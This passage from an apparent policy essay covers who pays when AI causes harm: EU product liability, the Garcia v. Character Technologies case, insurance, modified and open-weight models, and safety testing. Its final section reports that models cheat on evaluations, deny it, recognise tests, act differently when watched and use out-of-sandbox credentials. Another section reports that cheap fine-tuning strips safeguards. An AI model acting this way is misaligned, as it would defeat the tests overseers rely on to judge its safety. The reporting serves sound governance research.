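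If a defective component makes a finished product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker. A component can be intangible, including a digital service that the product needs to work. A rented model seems to fit this description well. The patient could therefore sue the scribe company, the model provider or both, and could collect the full amount from either if both are liable. The doctor's failure to notice the error would not reduce what these companies owe the patient.

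The Directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

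A product is also presumed defective when it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The AI Act's documentation duties for model providers are probably too remote from a wrong dose to count. Its accuracy rules for high-risk products would fit much better, but they don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. The delay to those rules also weakens patients' claims for compensation, unless the scribe breaks another rule, such as one for medical devices.

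The provider's best defence is to prove that the scribe company's design caused the defect, because a component maker isn't liable in that case. It could blame the prompt, for example, or the scribe company's removal of a check on doses. The provider can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. This defence is harder to use for a rented model, because the relevant time includes the whole period in which the model stays under the manufacturer's control. Nor can a provider escape liability by showing that the model was safe at launch if the provider's later update caused the defect, or if it failed to supply an update that the model needed to stay safe.

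The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A hospital that loses money because of bad notes can't claim under it, and neither can a company in Hugging Face's position. A job applicant rejected by a biased model would also have to rely on another law.

People bringing claims like these still have to rely on national rules, which often require them to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove when AI was involved. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

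### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

American courts have hardly tested whether the supplier of a model is liable for another company's product. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

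Google didn't run the app. But according to Garcia's complaint, the founders had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google, which refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left and started Character.AI. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model, and it hired the founders back.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. At that stage a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Google did anything wrong. Google told Law360 that it had not designed the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

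Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to the app's design and had supplied computing power that the app could not exist without. The judge thought this was enough for the claim to proceed, though it would not have been enough if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. She contrasted the case with one in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker but had not taken a substantial part in integrating them.

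An ordinary model provider can hardly deny that it supplies a component, but it sells the same model to thousands of companies on standard terms, so it takes little part in designing any one scribe. The patient would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective, which is difficult when the same behaviour can be right in one product and wrong in another.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI do wrong. Such a claim requires actual knowledge and substantial help. To show knowledge, Garcia relied partly on internal research in which Google's employees had warned about the dangers of its models. On help, the judge distinguished Google's services, which Garcia said Google had tailored to Character.AI's needs, from services that anyone can use. A provider that offers only services of the second kind would have a better defence on this point.

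These rules could discourage some safety work. A provider that studies its model's flaws creates evidence that it knew about them, and one that sends engineers to help a scribe company with clinical checks becomes more involved in designing the product. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a company can also be liable for dangers it should have known about.

The defendants also argued that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the US Constitution. The judge wasn't prepared to accept this so early in the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* quotes her reasoning that the app's alleged design defects made the harmful conversations possible.

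No jury decided whether Google was liable. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, on terms that were not available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits*). Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* describes this as a settlement in principle that still had to be finalised. The ruling shows that a claim against a model's supplier can survive the first challenge, but it is one trial court's decision about an unusually close relationship between Google and Character.AI. Lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT don't resolve whether a model provider is liable for harm done through another company's application either, because OpenAI provides both the model and the application.

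### Contracts can move the cost back

Even if a patient can hold the model provider liable, the provider may not bear the cost. Suppose the patient collects a $2 million court award from the provider. If the scribe company has promised to reimburse the provider for such claims, it then owes the provider $2 million. If the patient collects from the scribe company instead, its contract with the provider may limit what the company can recover to, say, the $100,000 it paid in fees that year.

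In the EU, a contract can't take away the patient's rights. Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal blog, therefore advises businesses to review their supplier contracts and insurance. But under the Directive, how companies divide the cost among themselves depends largely on national law. The Directive expressly lets customers waive their right to recover money from a small software company, which could help a start-up that supplies a specialised component. It has no such rule for large model providers, whose contract terms would depend on national law.

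A scribe company might accept liability in return for a lower fee, which could be sensible if it is best able to prevent the error. The problem is greater when the flaw is in the model, because forty scribe companies can't repair it and a provider that has moved the cost to them has less reason to fix it.

### When higher fees cancel out liability

A provider that can't avoid liability by contract can still recover the cost through higher fees. Tsoy examines this in an appendix, for providers that charge per token. If the law only moves an existing cost from the firms to the provider, fees rise, and safety and profits stay the same. Suppose a scribe company pays $10 in accident costs for every thousand notes. If the law moves $6 of this to the provider, the provider raises its fees by $6. The scribe company then pays $4 in accident costs and $6 in added fees, which is still $10.

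This result depends on the appendix's assumption that the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's own safety work as well as the fee. The provider can therefore insist on careful work from a firm whose accidents it will pay for. In practice, a provider often can't see whether a scribe company runs its clinical tests. If it charged careful and careless companies the same fee, moving liability to the provider would weaken each company's reason to run those tests.

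The result is different when the law makes companies pay for harm that patients used to bear themselves. In Tsoy's formulas, the firms' safety target then rises or falls with

(1 − a − a_p − w)(b + b_p)

Here a and b are the accident and production costs from the basic model, and b is the part that safety data can reduce. The provider's cost of running the AI model is w. The new liability adds a_p to the costs that data can't reduce and b_p to those it can. The 1 is the most any customer would pay for a product.

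A new liability that doubled b and left a unchanged would raise the safety target from 100 to 141, as the fines did in the earlier example with 20 firms. But if the provider had to pay only for accidents that no training could prevent, sales would be less profitable and the firms would have less reason to invest in safety. If this liability used up 1 percent of the gap between 1 and the other unavoidable costs, the target would fall to about 99.5. The fall can't be large in this model, because firms would stop using AI if the liability cost them more than AI saved.

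So which company pays for a harm matters less than whether any company pays. But Tsoy's analysis assumes that companies can pay what they owe. If they can't, moving liability to a large provider can make a difference.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a scribe company worth $3 million has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million in harm. A better test would cost $40,000 a year and halve the risk, preventing $50,000 of expected harm, so it would be worth buying. But because the company can lose only $3 million, the test would save it just $15,000, and the company wouldn't buy it. If the provider also had to pay, it would be liable for the remaining $7 million, which would give it a reason to require the test or to refuse to supply companies without insurance.

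Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how little victims may be able to rely on a company's promise to pay. The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), but filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It said that high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and "regulatory engagement" had contributed to its lack of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The German site F-NEWS, in *Character.AI ist insolvent*, cites Reuters as reporting losses of $8 million to $9 million a month from computing and staff. The lawsuits were therefore only one of several causes, and it is unclear how much they contributed.

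F-NEWS, citing Reuters, reports that the five settlements from January were neither final nor paid when the company filed. The families may now have to wait for payment along with the company's other creditors. Before the filing, Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, the Los Angeles Times reports. Nobody has published the size of the settlements, so it is unclear whether Disney's payment and the proceeds of any other sale would cover them. The bankruptcy doesn't automatically end claims against other defendants such as Google, which is much more likely to be able to pay.

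Character.AI had its own model, so it isn't an example of a small company that rented one. But many application developers are smaller than it was, and a company could put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

### Strict liability and near misses

Even the largest provider couldn't pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in 2024. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI, so they would have to pay however careful they had been. American courts already apply strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. He would also let courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened.

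The case for strict liability is strongest when nobody knows how to make a system safe. In a negligence claim, a court usually asks which available precaution the company failed to take. If no precaution was available, the victim may lose, even if the company should have waited before building the system. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not a precaution was available, so it has a reason to invest in safety research or slow down. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would move American law partway towards strict liability.

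The Hugging Face break-in shows why near misses matter. OpenAI's models did only modest damage, so ordinary compensation would be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a break-in usually causes $10 million in harm, but that one in a thousand causes $1 trillion. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, it would never pay for the other $900 billion of the worst case. A court could add a thousandth of that amount, or $900 million, to the damages for each ordinary break-in. The developer would then pay roughly the full expected cost of its risks while it still could.

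Nobody knows the real ratio, however. If one break-in in a hundred became a disaster, the extra charge would be about $9 billion, but if only one in ten thousand did, it would be $90 million. Judges and juries are poorly placed to choose between these figures. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in this example they are ninety times the compensation.

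Under strict liability, a provider may also hold back a model that would do more good than harm, because it pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. The problem is worse if the provider also has to pay for harm that users could have prevented more easily. Weil's approach is therefore easier to defend for dangerous abilities and loss of control than for errors in clinical notes.

### Compulsory insurance

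Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to have liability insurance. This would help victims when the developer can't pay, and it would give an insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't require insurance, but it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money.

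An insurance requirement has its own problems. If no insurer will cover a model, the requirement becomes a ban, and private insurers decide who may develop AI. Insurers may also demand more paperwork than small providers can handle. And an insurer pays only up to the limit of the policy, so it has little reason to care whether a disaster causes $10 billion in damage or $1 trillion. A requirement might work best for accidents that cost more than a small company could pay but no more than an insurer could.

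### How premiums could reward a safer model

Insurance could also affect providers through their customers. Suppose a scribe company expects $100,000 in claims a year with one model and $60,000 with another. If its premium reflects the difference, the company saves $40,000 a year by using the safer model, and that model's provider can charge more. The insurer can also test the model once for all forty scribe companies, which might not pay for a test individually. However, if everyone pays the same premium, insurance gives companies less reason to be careful, because others pay for their accidents.

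In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers set premiums using safety test scores and a system's safeguards. Insurers normally rely on past claims, but AI changes too quickly for this. By the report's estimate, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Claims from two years ago would mostly involve models that nobody uses any more. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the other contributors include insurers and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of them would benefit if this market grew.

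Insurers have helped improve safety before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it developed safety standards. Another project pooled malpractice claims from different hospitals and used them to improve medical practice, which helped reduce deaths. Both depended on insurers sharing work that would also help their competitors. AI insurers have the same free-rider problem with incident data.

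### What insurers cover now

Trout and colleagues find that most insurance for AI agents is "silent", meaning that an existing policy for professional liability or cyberattacks doesn't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay for AI accidents it never priced. A scribe company with such a policy may be well protected, but it gets no discount for choosing a safer model. Insurers may also underestimate the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

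Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies, while others explicitly cover it, on varying terms. Trout and colleagues think insurers could cover individual businesses for billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry works together. But they advise insurers to exclude some losses they can't yet insure, such as those caused by a failure at the company that supplies the model. A scribe company whose policy had that exclusion would be covered for harm caused by its own bad prompt, but might not be for harm caused by a flaw in the model, which it is least able to prevent. The scribe company or the patient would then bear the cost unless one of them could recover it from the provider.

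### Why shared models are hard to insure

Insurers exclude such failures because a single one can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. Suppose instead that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only risk is a 1 percent chance each year that it fails and costs every business $1 million. The insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but once in a hundred years it has to pay $1 billion. It has to keep that money available or buy cover from other insurers, and both raise the premium.

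Having more providers would only partly help. If the businesses were split equally among three models that failed independently, one failure would cost about $333 million, but the chance of at least one failure in a year would be almost 3 percent. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three providers. Models from different providers also make many of the same mistakes, so their failures may not be independent.

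An insurer can limit its exposure by covering customers of several providers, but someone still has to bear the risk of a failure that affects the whole market. Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual fund through which the leading developers would insure each other. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and government support for the largest losses. They point to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which insurers withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stalled.

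A mutual insurance fund would give each developer a reason to watch the others, since all of them would pay for one company's disaster. The developers would also understand the technology better than most insurers do. But they compete and might not want to share what they know about their models. Government support would keep insurance available after a disaster, but taxpayers would bear part of the cost of unsafe models unless developers paid for that support according to their risk.

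## Who is responsible when a model is modified or its weights are public?

Model-level duties depend on the provider's safeguards still being in place when people use the product. A modifier (a company that trains an existing model further) can weaken those safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do so without the provider's knowledge. The provider may then have met all its legal duties while the public uses a version that lacks the safeguards.

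### How well safeguards survive further training

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, review research which found that people can undo a model's safety training fairly cheaply while keeping most of its abilities. They can also weaken it by accident. In one study, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened the safeguards of both open-weight and rented models. A medical scribe company that fine-tuned a model on ordinary consultations could end up with one that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The company would probably not notice, because it tests for missing drugs and wrong doses.

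A provider that sells access to its model can at least inspect the training data its customers send. These checks help, but they did not stop researchers from fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4 through its interface to act on harmful instructions.

These studies date from 2023 and 2024, and providers have worked on sturdier safeguards since. But after investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) jointly reported that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open-weight model. A US government institute had identified that model as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks so far.

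People who modify a model can also make it more capable. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of techniques for doing this, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

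However, confirmed cases of harm from modified models are rare. Williams and colleagues think this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm and journalists seldom look at the underlying model. Modifiers can clearly weaken safeguards, but nobody knows how often this has hurt anyone.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the AI Act, a provider stays responsible for any later training it does on its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that such training never creates a new model, even when another company does it on the provider's behalf. This makes it harder for a provider to avoid its duties by having a subsidiary do the risky training.

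Other companies become providers if they significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission will judge this case by case. The Commission will generally presume a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

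For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is therefore 10^25. Suppose this model has 200 billion parameters, and the scribe company fine-tunes it on 100,000 consultations of 2,000 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^8) = 2.4 × 10^20

| Amount of training | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
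|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 × 10^25 | 300% |
| One-third line | 10^25 | 100% |
| Modification using 1 percent of the original computing power | 3 × 10^23 | 3% |
| The scribe company's fine-tuning | 2.4 × 10^20 | 0.0024% |

The scribe company would need more than four billion consultations to reach the line.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power the original training took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this is a third of 10^25 operations for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 for others. In the example, this would lower the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, still far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

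The European Commission set the line this high so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Even a company that crosses it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. This is understandable because so many people and companies modify models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Hugging Face alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, and many of them seem to be modified versions of others. The AI Office has too few staff to supervise all these models.

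### What the rule catches and misses

The rule covers a company that puts a large model through long additional training, for example to make it work well in another language. Such a company can probably afford to comply. But the rule misses modifications that remove safeguards with little training, because it depends on how much computing power the training used, not on what the training changed.

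The line also rises with the computing power used to train the original model. If a provider used 3 × 10^26 operations, a modifier could add 9 × 10^25 without triggering the presumption, even though that is nine times the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model. The Commission could still find a significant change, but it would first have to learn about the modification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that there is no independent technical way to check the computing power companies report, or to detect whether they avoided a threshold through fine-tuning or distillation.

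Another part of the AI Act fills some of the gap. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk product becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining counts as a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen in the product's original assessment. So a hospital group that retrained a high-risk diagnostic tool in a way not foreseen in that assessment would become responsible for it, however little computing power it used. But these rules don't apply yet, and they don't cover somebody who turns a general-purpose model into a hacking tool.

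The law could instead assign responsibility by the kind of modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but counts larger fine-tuning, training on human feedback and bypassing safeguards as substantial. This would cover a cheap modification that strips out refusals. It might also cover a scribe company that trains its model on doctors' corrections, a form of human feedback, even though this training probably improves the notes.

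### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which a government could combine. One would require model providers to plan for modification by testing how dangerous their models could become after further training, monitoring or limiting fine-tuning done on their own computers, checking who their customers are, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Many providers say they already do some of this, and the law would still apply only to a few well-resourced companies. But the regulator might be unable to act against a modifier directly, and no provider can foresee every modification.

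A cautious provider might also forbid most modification, which could make products less safe. In Tsoy's example, safety fell sharply when the firms could not add safety work of their own. Monitoring raises privacy problems too, because the scribe company's training data consists of conversations between doctors and patients.

Another approach is to put duties on modifiers, such as registering, testing the modified model, restoring lost safeguards and reporting incidents. A regulator could then stop a dangerous modification, and honest companies would know what the law requires. But modifiers range from individuals to multinationals, and their number is growing quickly. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Small companies might leave the market, or ignore the rules because they expect nobody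 to check. Many also can't see enough of a rented model to tell whether they have weakened it.

Governments could also publish voluntary guidance and clarify how negligence law applies to modifiers, without imposing new duties. This is less burdensome, and courts can deal with dangers that legislators didn't predict. But a person who removes safeguards on purpose won't follow guidance, and victims who sue would have the same trouble proving fault as the patient with the wrong dose.

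Williams and colleagues recommend guidance as a minimum. They say governments that regulate model providers should require those providers to account for how others might modify their models. Governments should impose duties directly on modifiers only if enough harm still occurs, and only on those who modify a model that the law already covers. The duties would apply to a modifier that knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe it had made the risk unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had reduced the risk.

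Heavy use of computing power could be one warning sign. A suggested starting point is perhaps 10 percent of the threshold that brings a provider under the law. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the one-third threshold in the example but about 4,000 times what the scribe company used.

This test is better than the one-third rule because it depends on what the modification did. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", since a company that never tests its modified model can say it didn't know. Requiring the provider to list the modifications that damage its safeguards would make that excuse harder to use. Waiting for evidence of harm also makes more sense for errors in clinical notes, where regulators can learn from a series of cases, than for biological weapons, where the first confirmed case of help from a modified model could be a catastrophe.

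### When anyone can download the model

Most of a provider's duties become ineffective after it publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer monitor or recall the model. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

The EU nevertheless exempts many open-weight providers from its documentation duties, and exempt providers outside the EU don't need a representative there. The reasoning is that openness itself provides transparency and supports research. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and distribute the model, and must not make money from it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that a licence requiring payment for commercial use disqualifies the model.

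Publishing the weights is therefore not always enough to qualify for the exemption. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. Products above a certain size must also carry Moonshot's branding. A lawyer could reasonably argue that these conditions rule out the exemption.

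The exemption doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. This limit is sensible because a provider can't take back a model's most dangerous abilities after publishing it. But a duty to reduce risk after release has little effect once the model is on thousands of private computers. The provider has to do most of the work of reducing risk before publication, when it can still change the model or decide not to release it.

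A scribe company can become a model's provider even without modifying it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this happens if a developer outside the EU expressly excludes use in the EU and the scribe company builds the model into a product it sells there anyway. The scribe company could then have to document training it knows nothing about.

### Safety that travels with the weights

Moonshot tried to make a model safer in a way that would last after its release. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed this from two stages of training but kept general programming skills. A user can delete a filter that blocks dangerous answers, because the filter is a separate program. Missing knowledge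 is probably harder to restore, because somebody has to teach it to the model again.

The precautions had a modest effect. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions. The released model still outperformed its predecessor, so the precautions reduced the gain in hacking ability but didn't eliminate it. The scores don't measure how hard it would be for a modifier to restore the lost ability.

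Moonshot said it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative to other companies' models, so as those improve, Moonshot can release more dangerous models and still meet it.

Open-weight models are close behind the leading closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. It had been six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The House committees' report gives a similar figure for one model. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back five months earlier, so defenders got only a short head start.

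### Do duties at home send customers abroad?

If legal duties in the United States make American models more expensive or harder to use, businesses may switch to foreign models whose providers have no such duties. The companies in the House investigation had moved towards Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on an earlier Kimi model. Airbnb and DoorDash also used Chinese models. *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 percent of American requests on the platform in August 2026, measured in tokens. The true share may be higher, because these figures leave out companies that run a model on their own computers.

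But safety duties don't seem to be the main reason these companies switched. The three companies told the committees that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Suppose an American model charges $30 to process text that a Chinese one processes for $1, and a safety duty adds 5 percent to the American price. The saving from switching rises from $29 to $30.50, which would change few decisions. The United States also had no federal law on model safety when the companies switched.

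Duties that restrict what customers may do could matter more than duties that raise the price. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". A law that pushed American providers to forbid most fine-tuning would widen this difference. Sudden withdrawals like the one in June 2026 also widen it, because they give a business a good reason to keep a model that nobody can switch off.

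Whether switching to a downloaded model makes people less safe depends on the harm. A medical scribe company that switches may have no supplier to fix the model's flaws, so clinical errors could become more common. Law-abiding businesses' choice of model matters much less for cyberattacks, because criminals can already download Chinese models. For that risk, it matters more whether the extra customers help foreign developers build stronger models.

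Chinese developers are also subject to some law. According to The Indian Express, China proposed export controls in October that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The House committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. This could reduce the danger, but it would also create difficulties for American companies that depend on those models.

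Customers can also move back. Cursor told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

When a government can't regulate a model's provider, the company that builds the product may be the only one it can regulate. This strengthens the case for application-level rules, which apply whatever country the model came from. Such rules are also less likely to backfire in this situation. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a provider that gets no share of a product's revenue does no safety work even without a rule, so a rule for the company building the product can't make the provider do less.

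Such rules work better if people know which model a product contains. The House committees warn that somebody can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' recommendations include an AI bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. A hospital could use one to check whether its AI scribe contains a model with a known flaw.

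The committees' evidence that Chinese models are themselves unsafe is weaker. Uren calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy", because the problems they warn of, which ordinary tests might miss, could occur in any AI system. DoorDash already treats all its models' output as untrusted and puts several overlapping safeguards around the models, precautions that would help with an American model too.

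### The case for open weights

A scribe company that runs a downloaded model can keep patient data on its own machines. It can also keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes, so a supplier's update won't change its notes. Researchers can look for flaws without the provider's permission, and people who modify a model sometimes find ways to make it safer. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and an open model did help Hugging Face in July. Open weights also reduce the concentration of power that worries Howard.

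For these reasons, several critics of America's dependence on Chinese models want more open-weight models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer ones a national priority, although he accepts that users can often remove their safeguards. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour usually protects companies from liability if they meet set conditions. This could bring more American developers into the market, but if it covered liability for injuries, an injured patient might be able to claim only against a small company that had modified the model and couldn't pay.

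The House committees recommend a national programme that would give American developers public computing power, lawful access to leading American models for training, and the federal government as a customer. Uren supports the idea and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against letting others train on their models' output. If the government paid for these models, it could require developers to remove dangerous training data before release, as Moonshot did. Businesses that chose the models for their price would then get some safety that didn't depend on a filter, though attackers could still use the more dangerous models that people have already downloaded.

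## How can regulators and buyers tell whether a model is safe enough?

A government that paid developers to remove dangerous material from a model's training data would have to check that they had done it. Every other incentive also requires a way to check safety. A regulator can only enforce a minimum safety standard that it can measure, an insurer can only give a discount for a difference it can detect, and a hospital can only pay more for the safer AI scribe if it knows which one that is. If nobody can tell which of two models is safer, the provider that spends less on safety has lower costs and sells just as much.

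### What a clean test result shows

Errors in clinical notes are fairly easy to measure. A hospital can run an AI scribe on recorded consultations and have doctors count the mistakes. Suppose they find no wrong dose in 1,000 notes. If a share p of all notes contained one, the chance of n clean notes in a row would be (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent once p is more than about 3/n. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 3 notes in 1,000 have a wrong dose. In a hospital group that writes a million notes a year, that could still mean 3,000 wrong doses. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, doctors would have to check about three million notes and find no wrong dose, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes per note.

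This method can't rule out rare disasters, so testers look for abilities and habits that would make one possible, such as skill at breaking into a practice network. Test results can understate a model's abilities if the prompt is poor, or overstate them if the model cheats. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five tried to cheat, for example by looking up answers online or probing the software that ran the test. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

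More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks cheating depends more on how a provider trains its model than on how capable the model is. If so, providers can reduce cheating, and buyers who measure it could reward them for doing so.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Current models often suspect they are being tested. In one test that AISI ran before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure is for that test alone and doesn't show how often the model was sure it was being evaluated.

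Models can also tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of chats and longer agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 89 percent of the time. The weakest models scored 76 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. At each of the three companies whose models the study compared over time, the newest model did best, so models released since then are probably even better.

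Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI looked for written signs that six models suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, these signs appeared in 57 to 84 percent of attempts at one test, but in only 5 to 24 percent of sessions from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. As an invented example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of tasks when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of test tasks and 10 percent of real ones, it will break the rule in 1 percent of test tasks and 4.5 percent of real ones.

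Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI found that the models that reasoned most about how they were being assessed obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). A model that decides a scenario is artificial may think that breaking the rules in it does no harm. Testers therefore can't correct their results by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

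Progress on safety is hard to measure when models suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

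Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. It found them in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. That rise seems too small to explain the whole drop from 21 to 3.1 percent, though the two measurements come from different tests. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A buyer would need to know both to interpret the safety results.

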